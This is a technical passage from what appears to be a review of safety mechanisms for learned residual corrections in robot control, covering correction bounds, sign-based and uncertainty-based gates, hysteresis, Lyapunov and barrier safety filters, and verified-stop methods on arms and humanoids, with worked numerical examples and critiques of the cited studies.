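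The main concern is that the guarantee is conditional, and Kim and colleagues address it in the paper. If the baseline satisfies the three assumptions in its operating region, the correction cannot push the error beyond the stated radius, whatever the network outputs. They regard their measurements of $c_x$ as evidence that the baseline does satisfy them, and say that assuming the region exists is standard practice for MPC. Their account of the proof is fair, and few other residual controllers come with both an explicit bound and a test against a hostile policy. But measurements from simulation can only make the assumptions more plausible. For the arm as they ran it, the evidence that a bad correction stays harmless comes mainly from the hostile-policy test.

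Their formula also cannot be moved to a humanoid unchanged. It allows a larger correction as the error grows, because the arm's controller then removes more cost at each step. For a standing humanoid, the spare margin shrinks as the error grows. In the pendulum model, the foot lets the centre of pressure move 10 cm forward. If a push puts the capture point $\xi$ cm ahead and the correction can shift the centre of pressure back by $b$ cm, the robot recovers without a step only if

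$$b < 10 - \xi.$$

When the capture point is at 2 cm, the correction can be almost 8 cm, but at 9 cm the correction has to stay below 1 cm. The limit is tightest when the robot most needs correcting. A limit on size alone also restricts corrections that would push the robot back towards balance.

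## Deciding when and in which direction the correction may act

Two corrections of similar size can have opposite effects on a robot's balance. In the pendulum model, suppose a push has put the capture point 7 cm ahead and the baseline moves the centre of pressure to 8 cm. The capture point then moves back at 3.3 cm per second. If a learned correction shifts the centre of pressure back by 1.5 cm, the capture point instead moves forward at about 1.7 cm per second, and the robot must step or fall. If the correction shifts the centre of pressure forward by 2 cm, the capture point moves back three times as fast as under the baseline alone. A bound tight enough to rule out the harmful correction, just under 1 cm, also removes more than half of the helpful one.

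A gate can treat the two differently, but only if some signal tells them apart while the robot is moving.

### Signals that can open or close a gate

Tracking error is available at every step and for each joint separately. The state-dependent bound that Kim and colleagues derived already gates the correction on this signal, because the bound is zero when errors are small. But tracking error is useful only with a good reference. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) compares each joint with a recording of the frozen policy moving without faults, matched by the phase of the stride. A robot that correctly changes its stride on a slope also deviates from such a recording, even without a fault.

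A gate can also respond to falling performance. The same researchers kept a running average $\bar R$ of the reward and adjusted the correction's gain $g$ by

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + k\,\mathbb{1}[\bar R_t < R^* - \delta] - \lambda g_t,$$

where $R^*$ is the best average so far and the bracket equals 1 when performance has dropped by more than $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. With $k = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, the gain climbs towards 0.5 during a lasting drop and halves about every 34 steps after recovery. In a test on a simulated two-legged runner with weakened motors, removing the performance-based regulation of gain and learning cut the total reward from 7,239 to 5,843. None of the other parts they removed mattered as much for that fault.

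Performance is a slow signal for deciding when the correction may act, and it doesn't show which joint is at fault. If the running average gives the newest reward a weight of 0.1, it reflects about 65% of a sudden drop after ten steps. At 50 steps per second, ten steps take 0.2 seconds, roughly the time in which a humanoid's uncorrected balance error doubles. Using this signal outside the simulator also requires the robot to measure its own reward.

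A gate that compares the correction's sign with the baseline's requires no extra sensing or waiting. Other gates use the baseline's uncertainty about the current state or a record of when a person intervened.

### The Stability Alignment Gate

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* introduced a gate in March 2026 that combines magnitude, direction, performance and tracking error. The baseline is a frozen policy, and the correction is learned while the robot runs. A fixed layer of random features feeds two sets of weights, one fast and one slow, and both are updated using the tracking error.

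For joint $j$, the gate scales the raw correction $a^{\text{res}}_j$ by a global gain $\gamma$ and a per-joint gain $\beta_j$:

$$u_j = \gamma\,\beta_j\,a^{\text{res}}_j.$$

The direction rule then compares signs. If the correction opposes the baseline's command $a^{\text{nom}}_j$ at that joint, the gate keeps only a fraction $\kappa$ of it, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$u_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(a^{\text{nom}}_j)\operatorname{sgn}(a^{\text{res}}_j) \ge 0,\\ \kappa\,u_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

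The global gain follows performance. With $\bar J$ the smoothed reward, $J^*$ its normal level and $J_{\min}$ the lowest value since the current drop began,

$$\gamma = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,\gamma_{\max}]}\!\left(\gamma_{\min} + k_\gamma\,\frac{J^* - \bar J}{J^* - J_{\min} + \xi}\right),$$

where $\xi$ keeps the denominator above zero. The per-joint gain rises wherever the tracking error $e_j$ exceeds a threshold $\bar e_j$:

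$$\beta_j \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[\beta_{\min},\beta_{\max}]}\big(\beta_j + k_\beta\,\mathbb{1}[|e_j| > \bar e_j]\big).$$

Finally, the software enforces the bounds $\|u\| \le \varepsilon$ and $|u_j| \le \varepsilon_j$.

Suppose two joints have baseline commands of 0.5 and −0.3, and both receive a raw correction of 0.1. The global gain is 0.5, the per-joint gains are 1 and 1.5, and $\kappa$ is 0.2. Scaling gives corrections of 0.05 and 0.075. The second has the opposite sign to its baseline command, so the gate multiplies it by $\kappa$, reducing it to 0.015.

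While performance is still falling, $\bar J$ is itself the lowest value so far, so the fraction in the global gain formula is close to 1 whether the drop is 2% or 50%, unless $\xi$ is large compared with the drop. Once the gate registers a loss, a minor disturbance can therefore give the correction nearly as much authority as a serious one. A milder response to minor losses requires a $\xi$ that is large compared with those losses.

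### What the direction rule contributed

The researchers tested parts of the gate on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They multiplied the friction by 2.1 mid-run and counted the steps until the smoothed reward had recovered half of its drop. Each condition had 30 trials, and each trial ended 4,500 steps after the change.

| Version | Steps to recover half the drop |
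|---|---|
| Raw correction | no recovery within 4,500 |
| With a bound | about 3,834 |
| With the direction rule | 448 |
| With the full gate | 189 |

The direction rule accounts for most of the improvement, and the gains cut the remaining time by more than half. Trials that never recover count as 4,500 steps, so an average of 3,834 steps may include some quick recoveries and many runs that never recovered.

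The recovery times also exaggerate the effect on the robot. The frozen policy alone did not make up half the drop in time, but near the end of the run it still earned about 93% of its normal reward, compared with 96.5% with the full gate. In this test the gate shortened a modest loss of performance rather than preventing a fall.

They also varied the number of random features to see whether a larger network could substitute for a better gate. Larger networks brought no consistent gain. The one figure that doesn't fit is the recovery time of 777 ± 388 steps for the version with only a bound and 10,000 features. It may be a misprint, and someone would need to repeat the run before relying on it. If it is correct, a larger network can partly make up for a missing direction rule.

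Another test removed one part of the gate at a time after a 15% increase in body mass. Without the direction rule, recovery took 3,367 steps instead of 168. The frozen policy with no correction needed 1,950, so by this measure an undirected correction was worse than none. By total reward, however, the undirected correction was only 2% worse than the full gate and 7% better than the frozen policy. Removing a filter that lets only rapid changes reach the learner raised the recovery time to 1,127 steps, while removing the gain modulation raised it only to 174. How much the gains matter seems to depend on what has changed, but the direction rule mattered a great deal in both tests.

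### When the baseline pushes the wrong way

The direction rule assumes that the baseline's command still helps after the change. That was reasonable in these tests, which weakened the motors, added mass or altered the friction. A weakened motor, for example, needs a larger command than the baseline gives, so the right correction has the same sign as the baseline's command.

A motor that has become too strong, or that turns the wrong way, needs the opposite. Let $e$ be the error of one joint, and let the baseline command $a = -0.5e$. The error after one step is

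$$e_{k+1} = e_k + b\,a_k,$$

where $b$ is the strength of the motor. With the normal value of 1, the error halves at each step. The table shows the factor that multiplies the error after two faults, using $\kappa = 0.2$ for the gate. The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1.

| Fault | No correction | Opposing correction, no gate | Opposing correction, gated | Agreeing correction |
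|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor five times too strong, correction of $0.15e$ | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.35 | −2.25 |
| Motor reversed, correction of $1.0e$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

With the overly strong motor, a correction less than a third as large as the baseline's command would stabilise the joint, but the gate cuts it to a fifth and the error keeps growing. The gate lets a correction that increases the error through in full. With the reversed motor, the right correction must be larger than the baseline's command, so a tight bound would block it even without a gate.

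A correction that learns from tracking error can fail in the same way as the gate. Jayasinghe and colleagues used an update rule that strengthens the command in the direction that should reduce the error. This rule assumes that a positive command moves the joint in a positive direction. With a reversed motor, the correction would learn to push in the same direction as the baseline, and both would drive the joint away from its target.

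Faults of this kind can come from wrong software settings as well as damage. In *ActionShift*, Attri changed the order, sign, scale and other conventions of the commands that trained policies sent to simulated arms. Success at picking up a cube fell from 100% to zero. A network used to identify the change from ordinary motion did no better than chance on the signs. When the software chose from a list of nine possible settings, success recovered to 93%, and six small test movements raised it to 99%.

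Control theory also offers a method for motors whose direction is unknown. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the command is $u = N(k)\,x$, where $x$ is the error, $k$ grows at the rate $x^2$, and $N(k) = k\sin\sqrt{k}$. While an error persists, $N$ swings between positive and negative with increasing strength until it has the right sign and is large enough. During a wrong swing, the system moves further from its target, as *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) notes. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) shows that the method can also fail if the model leaves out fast dynamics. A standing humanoid can't tolerate many wrong swings. It is much safer to find a reversed motor by moving each joint slightly before the robot bears weight and checking the direction and distance, although this won't catch a fault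 that appears later.

The sign comparison has another weakness when the commands are joint position targets, as in the revised description of the Go1 (the earlier version describes them as torques). A target's sign usually shows which side of the default pose it is on, not necessarily which way the motor pushes. Suppose a joint is at 20° and the baseline's target is 10°. The PD law pulls the joint back towards 10°. A correction of −2° strengthens that pull, but the gate weakens the correction because its sign is opposite to the target's. A correction of +2° passes in full although it reduces the pull. Comparing the signs of the torques that the PD law would produce avoids this problem.

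### What the proposition proves

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* supports the direction rule with a short proof. Let $A(u)$ add up the products $|a^{\text{nom}}_j u_j|$ over the joints where the correction agrees with the baseline, and $D(u)$ over those where it opposes it. For the gated correction $\tilde u$,

$$A(\tilde u) = A(u), \qquad D(\tilde u) = \kappa\,D(u), \qquad \|\tilde u\| \le \|u\|.$$

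The rule multiplies the opposing components by $\kappa$ and leaves the others alone, which directly proves that the gate never increases opposition to the baseline and never enlarges the correction. Reducing opposition does not necessarily make the robot more stable, and it fails to do so in the example with the overly strong motor. The researchers call the proposition "an interpretive result" and "not a stability theorem", and they note that it presumes a baseline that remains broadly stabilising after the change.

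They also use the input-to-state stability (ISS) argument for bounded corrections, which requires the frozen policy to be ISS near its normal gait. They assume this condition holds and describe it as an empirical operating regime, not a certified property.

The earlier gate by Jayasinghe and colleagues applied the sign test to the whole robot at once, suppressing the entire correction if the dot product $\sum_j a^{\text{nom}}_j a^{\text{res}}_j$ was negative. They chose this over a joint-by-joint rule to preserve coordination between joints. A correction that lifts a foot may need the hip and knee to move in a fixed proportion, and weakening only one of them misplaces the foot. But large commands dominate the sum. With baseline commands of 1.0 and −0.2 and a correction of 0.3 at both joints, the dot product is 0.24, so the correction passes in full and reverses the command at the second joint.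 The joint-by-joint rule with $\kappa = 0.2$ would let only 0.06 through at that joint. This protection may be worth the loss of coordination when a joint, such as an ankle, is critical for balance.

### Acting only where the baseline is uncertain

A gate can also leave the baseline alone wherever it seems to know what to do. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used this idea during training. Their baselines had learned arm tasks from demonstrations, and the command was

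$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{base}} & \text{if uncertainty} < \tau,\\ a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A gate based on uncertainty decided when the correction could act. It measured uncertainty either by the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations or by the disagreement between several baselines trained for the same task. The gate made training more efficient and beat the other methods on three simulated tasks with one type of baseline. In a task with camera images, training a correction without the gate caused the success rate to fall to zero early on, then recover. Correcting a group of baselines, with their disagreement as the gate signal, avoided this drop.

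However, the threshold $\tau$ shrinks exponentially to zero during training, so the finished correction acts everywhere. For one can-moving task, it fell to 37% of its starting value after 75,000 steps and to 5% after 225,000. The gate therefore limits exploration during training but not the correction's authority afterwards. With a constant threshold, the policy could not get far beyond the baseline's success rate, and a threshold that shrank to a fixed minimum led to a lower final success rate than one that shrank to zero.

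Dodeja and colleagues assume that a confident baseline is also correct. In two kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included random play, and the distance-based gate did not improve on the baseline. A gate based on disagreement between baselines worked better in those tasks.

A more basic problem with using the rule as a safety gate is that it gives the correction authority in unfamiliar states, where the correction network may also have little experience. The rule can also miss a change in the robot's physics, such as a reversed motor, because the robot starts out in familiar states. A designer who wants to use uncertainty for safety should therefore also measure the correction network's uncertainty and close the gate when it is high.

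### Learning the gate from human corrections

People who supervise a robot notice trouble before a task fails, so the timing of their corrections can be used to train a gate. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) did this in *When, Where, and What to Correct* with the right arm of Miroki, a humanoid robot. For each of three tasks, a person watched 8 to 10 attempts and added small adjustments with a handheld controller when needed. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the five steps before each adjustment. At run time, the classifier opens the gate when it predicts that a person would soon step in.

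A classifier trained on the steps before each adjustment opened the gate in all ten new attempts without a person, while one trained on the steps during adjustments opened it in none, probably because the person's input had already changed those states.

The human corrections also determined the directions in which the learned correction could act. Two or three combinations of the seven joints accounted for 96.0 to 97.7% of the squared size of the human adjustments. The researchers restricted the learned correction to these combinations and used reinforcement learning to choose its size and sign within them. Unlike the sign test, this rule allows the learned correction to oppose the baseline wherever people did so.

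| Task | Baseline | Copying human corrections | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Overall success rose from 12 of 36 trials (33.3%) with the baseline to 27 (75.0%). That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, although the gain on the marker alone could easily be. Copying the human corrections through the same gate succeeded only 11 times, so the corrections were more useful for showing when and where to correct than for providing exact commands. However, the copying policy could use all seven joints freely, which may explain part of its poor result.

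In the marker task, the gate recognised only 17 of 36 moments when a person had stepped in. A missed moment is fairly harmless when the correction is meant to improve precision, because the robot continues with the baseline. A miss would be much worse if the baseline could not keep the robot upright without the correction. Singh and colleagues also note that the gate depends on the task and on the person, because people differ in how early they intervene.

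### Chattering, deadbands and hysteresis

Any gate with a sharp threshold can *chatter*, or switch on and off rapidly. Suppose a gate opens when the tracking error exceeds 1°, the true error is close to 1° and the sensor noise is ±0.1°. At 50 steps per second, a correction of 3 N·m can then appear and disappear up to 25 times a second. This shakes the joint and heats the motor, even though the correction never exceeds its bound.

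A *deadband* is a range of small errors in which the correction stays at zero, so that it doesn't react to noise around the target. The correction still switches on and off at the deadband's edge unless it starts from zero there and grows with the error beyond the edge. Jayasinghe and colleagues also applied a deadband to learning, so that small errors could not slowly change the weights.

*Hysteresis* uses separate thresholds for opening and closing the gate, and between them the gate keeps its current state. If the gate opens at 1.2° and closes at 0.8°, noise of ±0.1° around 1° can no longer switch it.

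The description of the revised Stability Alignment Gate mentions a hysteresis band for the per-joint gain, but the formula has a single threshold and no term that lowers the gain. If $k_\beta$ is 0.01, a hundred brief noise spikes above the threshold raise the gain by 1, and it stays there. A version with hysteresis would raise the gain when the signal is above an upper threshold, lower it when the signal is below a lower one, and hold it in between.

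The direction rule can also chatter. When the baseline's command hovers around zero, its sign keeps changing, and with $\kappa = 0.2$ a correction of 0.3 jumps between 0.3 and 0.06. Opposing the baseline matters least near zero, so the rule can skip the sign test when the command is within a small deadband. This prevents most of the jumps, and changing the factor gradually outside the deadband removes the rest.

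Hysteresis does not prevent slow cycling. Suppose a lasting fault holds a joint 2° off target without the correction and 0.2° with it, and the joint approaches either value with a time constant of half a second. If the gate opens at 1.2° and closes at 0.8°, it closes about 0.26 seconds after opening because the error has fallen, and reopens about 0.20 seconds later because the fault is still there. This repeats about twice a second for as long as the fault lasts. A gain that varies continuously can settle at an intermediate level. Another remedy is to keep the gate open while the correction is still large, even if the error is small.

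Singh and colleagues control the switching with minimum on and off durations taken from the timing of the human corrections. This suits an arm lining up a marker with a groove, but on a standing humanoid, even a 0.2-second wait before the gate opens could be too long.

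## Checking the combined command with a safety filter

Bounds and gates act only on the correction, so they cannot help when the baseline's own command is dangerous. Suppose a gripper is 1 cm from a shelf, the baseline moves it towards the shelf at 10 cm/s, and the learned correction adds 2 cm/s. Most bounds would allow that correction, and even without it the gripper would hit the shelf in 0.1 seconds. A safety filter checks the combined 12 cm/s against the gripper's position and slows the gripper, whichever part of the command caused the danger.

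The filter needs a model that predicts how a command will move the robot from its current state, which a constant bound does not. But the filter can be less restrictive, because it checks the direction in which the correction pushes, while the bound that Kim and colleagues derived had to hold for the worst direction. If the model is wrong, the filter can pass a dangerous command or change a harmless one.

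### Returning to the target and staying inside a safe set

Most filters enforce one of two conditions. The *Lyapunov condition* requires the measure of error $V$ to fall at a minimum rate $\alpha$:

$$\dot V \le -\alpha V.$$

The *barrier condition* uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

So $h$ may shrink, but only slowly when it is already small. If $h$ is the distance to the shelf and $\alpha$ is 5 per second, the gripper may approach at 50 cm/s from 10 cm away, but at only 5 cm/s from 1 cm away. The filter would cut the commanded 12 cm/s to 5 cm/s.

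Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a cup stands between a gripper and its target. If the gripper moves straight to the target, the error decreases throughout the motion, but the gripper knocks the cup over. If the gripper stays still, it continues to satisfy the barrier condition but never reaches the target. A Lyapunov function $V$ also defines safe sets, since a state that starts with $V$ below some level stays below it, but these sets rarely match the shape of the free space around a cup.

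A designer can impose both conditions, but they may conflict. When the cup is directly ahead, every command that reduces the error fast enough may also bring the gripper too close to the cup. Designers usually relax the Lyapunov condition, so the gripper stays a safe distance from the cup but gets stuck in front of it.

### Finding the nearest safe torque

In May 2026, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, put a Lyapunov filter on a simulated arm with two joints. The baseline is Slotine and Li's adaptive law, and a network adds a correction of up to 10 N·m at each joint. A separate network supplies the Lyapunov function,

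$$V(x) = x^\top\big(L(x)L(x)^\top + \epsilon I\big)\,x,$$

where $x$ lists the joint angles, speeds, tracking errors and related quantities, $L$ is a matrix that the network computes from $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. This form makes $V$ positive everywhere except at $x = 0$, whatever the network outputs. It does not make $V$ fall, so the filter has to enforce that.

The torque enters the equations of motion linearly, so we can write them as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,\tau$. Here $f$ is the *drift*, the change that happens without any motor torque, and $g$ describes the effect of the torque. The rate of change of $V$ is then

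$$\dot V = \underbrace{\nabla V^\top f}_{a} + \underbrace{(g^\top \nabla V)^\top}_{b^\top}\tau,$$

and the Lyapunov condition becomes

$$b\cdot\tau \le c, \qquad c = -a - \alpha V.$$

For two joints, each torque is a point in a plane, and the safe torques fill the half of the plane on one side of a straight line. With more joints this region is called a half-space. If the combined torque $\tau$ already lies in it, the filter leaves the torque alone. Otherwise the nearest safe torque is on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs along $b$. Writing $\tau^* = \tau - \lambda b$ and requiring $b\cdot\tau^* = c$ gives $\lambda = (b\cdot\tau - c)/\|b\|^2$, so in general

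$$\tau^* = \tau - \frac{\max(0,\; b\cdot\tau - c)}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

For example, let $b = (2, 0)$, $c = 4$ and $\tau = (5, 1)$. Then $b\cdot\tau = 10$, which exceeds $c$ by 6. Dividing this excess by $\|b\|^2 = 4$ gives $\lambda = 1.5$, and the filter outputs $(5, 1) - 1.5\,(2, 0) = (2, 1)$. It leaves the second torque unchanged because that torque has no effect on $V$ at this moment.

The formula takes a few multiplications and no iterative solver. It also works for a single barrier condition, with the signs reversed. Enforcing several conditions at once generally requires a *quadratic program* (QP), an optimisation that finds the command closest to the original within all the limits.

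"Nearest" here means that a 1 N·m change at the wrist counts the same as a 1 N·m change at the shoulder. On a humanoid, the nearest command by this measure could upset the robot's balance, so designers usually weight torque changes differently from joint to joint.

### Where the torque has little effect

The size of the filter's change follows from the formula:

$$\|\tau^* - \tau\| = \frac{b\cdot\tau - c}{\|b\|}.$$

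A small violation can therefore require a very large change in torque if $b$ is small. With a violation of 0.6 and $\|b\| = 0.02$, the filter changes the torque by 30 N·m, three times the largest correction the network can make at one joint. Bounding the correction does not prevent this, because the filter acts after the bound. Cirrincione and Fagiolini found that the arm could become unstable near such states, where the division also magnifies rounding errors. Their published code only keeps $\|b\|^2$ from falling below $10^{-8}$, and at that limit the same violation would require a change of 6,000 N·m.

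They recommend switching the filter off when $\|b\|^2$ is below about 0.001. At that threshold, correcting a violation of 0.6 still requires changing the torque by 19 N·m, and below it, unsafe torques pass unchanged. In their tests, this reduced the instability but did not remove it, which suggests that the learned correction also contributed.

Where $b$ is exactly zero, no torque can change $\dot V$, and the condition $b\cdot\tau \le c$ becomes $0 \le c$. A safe torque then exists only if

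$$a + \alpha V \le 0 \quad\text{wherever } b = 0.$$

The drift alone must reduce $V$ fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the filter to have a solution in every state, assuming the motors can deliver unlimited torque.

Whether the drift condition holds depends on the choice of $V$. For example, a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², no friction or gravity and a target at zero has the dynamics $\ddot q = \tau$. The energy-like function $V = \tfrac12 q^2 + \tfrac12\dot q^2$ then gives $b = \dot q$. When the joint is at rest away from its target, $b$ is zero and $V$ is momentarily constant, so the drift condition fails for every positive $\alpha$. The stability proof for impedance control can use such a function because it requires only that $V$ never increase.

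A better choice is $V = \tfrac12 q^2 + \tfrac12 s^2$ with $s = \dot q + q$, which gives $b = s$. Where $s$ is zero, the joint is moving towards its target at $\dot q = -q$, so $V = \tfrac12 q^2$ and $\dot V = -q^2$. The drift condition then holds for any $\alpha$ up to 2 per second, but fails if $\alpha$ is set higher to require faster convergence.

For a learned $V$, nobody can check the condition by hand this way. Cirrincione and Fagiolini instead sample states where $b$ is almost zero and lower $\alpha$ if the condition fails at any of them. They also derive a bound on how far the Lyapunov condition could fail between sampled states, but it shrinks very slowly as they add samples. For their two-joint arm, which has a ten-dimensional state, halving the remaining uncertainty takes about 4,000 times as many samples. For the seven-joint arm they also simulated, which has a 35-dimensional state,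 it takes more than 100 billion times as many. They acknowledge that the bound is uninformative above ten dimensions.

Moving targets cause a further problem because the state $x$ contains the joint angles and speeds as well as the tracking errors. $V$ is therefore zero only if the arm is at rest with every joint at zero, and an arm that follows a moving target accurately can't stay in that state. So $V$ cannot keep falling at the required rate, and a filter that tries to enforce that rate must eventually reach states where no torque is sufficient or where the required torque grows without limit. The conditions for the exponential stability proof cannot hold throughout the sinusoidal motions used in the tests. Building $V$ from the tracking errors alone would avoid this conflict.

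### Allowing for errors in the model

The filter calculates $\dot V$ from a model $\hat f$ of the drift, and the real drift $f$ may differ. If $\|f - \hat f\|$ never exceeds $\delta$ and the slope $\|\nabla V\|$ never exceeds $L_V$, the calculated $\dot V$ is wrong by at most $L_V\delta$. Subtracting this margin from the limit restores the guarantee:

$$b\cdot\tau \le c - L_V\delta.$$

In the example with $c = 4$, a margin of 1 lowers the limit to 3 and changes the filter's output from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1)$. The filter also divides the margin by $\|b\|$, so once the condition is active, a margin of 0.5 adds 25 N·m to its change to the command when $\|b\|$ is 0.02. The drift condition must also hold with the margin included.

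The guarantee depends on the largest model error anywhere in the operating region, but training measures only the average error on the recorded data. The margin also leaves out errors in $g$, a term Cirrincione and Fagiolini treat as known from the arm's inertia. An unknown payload changes the inertia and therefore $b$. The resulting error in $\dot V$ grows with the torque, so a fixed margin may not cover it.

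### What each component contributed

Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested their controller with different parts switched on or off, carrying a 0.4 kg payload. They ran one trained controller with five random seeds per condition and measured the root-mean-square tracking error in radians:

| Version | Normal friction | Five times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| Correction, no filter | 0.397 | 0.327 |
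| Correction, filter with hand-derived $V$ | 0.397 | 0.374 |
| The same, with a learned friction model | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| Correction, friction model, filter with learned $V$ | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| The same, with a margin of 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.452 |

Most of the improvement came from the learned Lyapunov function. With it, the error was 41% lower than the baseline's under normal friction and 24% lower under high friction. The filter with the hand-derived function did no better than the unfiltered correction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's figures for the hand-derived function under high friction are 0.374 without the friction model and 0.327 with it, although they write that the model made no difference.

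With the safety margin, tracking was 6% worse than with the baseline alone under normal friction and 13% worse under high friction. The paper attributes this to the smaller range of torques the filter allowed, and concludes that the model error was small enough to do without a margin. The version without a margin tracked best, but it has no guarantee against model error. The test measured tracking error and did not record how often $V$ failed to fall, so it can't show whether the margin was needed. The paper's cautious estimate puts $L_V$ at up to 600. At that value, a margin of 0.5 covers a model error of only about 0.0008, so covering the worst case might require a much larger margin.

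A safety filter should rarely need to act, so a large gain in tracking is also unusual and suggests that the filter with the learned function worked as an additional controller. The baseline tracked poorly enough for one to help, since its error was nearly as large as the target motion, which swung the joints by only 0.5 and 0.4 radians. The 0.4 kg payload was also the most favourable for this controller, which tracked worse than the baseline at most other payloads.

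### Keeping a verified stop ready

A filter can also protect people without a Lyapunov or barrier function, by checking before every step that the robot could still stop in time. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, did this for a simulated six-joint arm working at a table with a person. A learned policy chose a new joint goal about five times a second, and the filter checked the motion 250 times a second:

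1. The software plans the next 4 ms of motion towards the goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path to a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm could sweep through before it stops, and all the space that the person could reach in that time.
3. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the next 4 ms.
4. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

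The arm starts at rest, which is safe under the industrial robot standard used here. Each new step comes with a verified stop, so the arm always has one available. This proof by induction doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

The proof depends on measuring the person's position within a known error and on the person's joints moving no faster than 2 m/s. This version of the proof also requires the arm to follow its planned path exactly. With the joint limits used in the simulation, a robot joint turning at 2 radians per second needs about 0.225 seconds to stop, and a person's hand could travel 45 cm in that time. The arm therefore has to slow down well before the person comes near.

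In tests with random goals and recorded human motion, the unfiltered policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes. The filtered policy had none, and both policies ended training with a success rate of about 65%. In roughly 10% of episodes, the person walked into the stopped arm, which the definition of safety allows. When the person blocked the direct path to the goal, only the filtered policy learned to go around.

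*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changed the method's training so that policies needed fewer emergency stops, and ran them on a real Schunk arm. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) relaxed the ban on contact by letting the arm touch a person if its kinetic energy is low enough. The permitted energy depends on the body part and on whether the arm could trap the person against something. A free person can withstand contact forces up to 20 times higher than a trapped one, so distinguishing the two cases lets the arm move much faster. Thumm and colleagues report that contact energies stayed below injury thresholds in their experiments.

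*X-Safe* (2026) aims for a safety filter that works across different robot arms. The filter's guarantees against collision are probabilistic and apply only to nearly static surroundings, so they would not cover a person reaching across a table.

Learned filters provide weaker guarantees but need less modelling. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes a network trained to estimate the collision risk of each action from a frozen policy. The filter passes low-risk actions, slightly adjusts riskier ones and hands control to a recovery policy when a collision seems likely. On a simulated Franka Panda arm, it reduced the collision rate from 70% to zero in 100 episodes, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In a simulated task of lifting an object over a wall, it raised the number of collision-free runs from 9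 to 130 out of 150. Collisions still occurred in the other 20 runs, so even a good risk estimate does not provide the guarantee of a verified stop.

### Barrier filters on humanoids

A humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, so stopping is not a safe default as it is for an arm bolted to a bench. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to estimate the states from which a given stopping behaviour will work. Most humanoid filters instead use barrier functions to prevent collisions with obstacles or the robot's own limbs and to keep joints within their limits, and leave balance to the underlying controller.

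Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, added filters to two existing learned controllers, TWIST2 and SONIC, without retraining them. One filter changes the reference motion before it reaches the controller. Another changes the joint torques afterwards, using a full model of the robot's dynamics. To disturb balance as little as possible, the torque filter prioritizes preserving the forces under the feet, then the motion of the hands, then the posture.

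In one test, a simulated G1 made a fast chopping motion with its hand towards a plane that marked the surface of a table. The researchers varied the table height and the speed of the motion over 100 trials for each version:

| Filter | Time past the surface, TWIST2 | Time past the surface, SONIC | Average deepest point, TWIST2 | Average deepest point, SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 18.9% | 424 mm | 253 mm |
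| Reference motion only | 12.6% | 7.6% | 100 mm | 65 mm |
| Torque only | 0.28% | 3.10% | 0.09 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Both | 0.05% | 0.29% | 0.02 mm | 0.25 mm |

Filtering the reference was not enough because the controllers overshot it. A residual correction added to the reference motion can therefore produce an unsafe movement even when the corrected reference is safe. The controllers also let the robot's arms collide with each other in about 38% of frames when the reference motion crossed them. Training had not prevented these self-collisions, although designers know about them at that stage. With both filters, the arms collided in 0.02% of frames for TWIST2 and in none for SONIC.

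Morton and colleagues repeated the chop on a real G1. The torque filter alone allowed small violations, especially in fast motion, because the real robot has delays, sensor noise and friction that the model lacks. Using both filters worked better. The model also assumes flat ground, known obstacle positions and known foot contacts. The researchers tested the torque filter only with both feet on the ground, so they haven't shown that it works during walking.

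A barrier condition applies only to the present moment, so a movement that satisfies it can still cause problems later. When the simulated robot walked towards a bar at head height, it could satisfy the condition by crouching or leaning backwards. Crouching worked, but leaning backwards made the motion unstable. In another case, a standing robot could not avoid an approaching obstacle without taking a step, and a higher-level rule was needed to determine when to step.

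*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on TOCABI, a 1.8 m humanoid weighing about 100 kg. The controller is model-based and has no learned correction. The filter limits the joint velocities, and a later stage calculates torques that track the limited velocities and keep the feet from slipping or tipping.

The filter's model is simply $\dot q = v + d$, where $v$ is the commanded velocity and $d$ covers everything that makes the real velocity different. To allow for $d$, the barrier condition gets an extra term:

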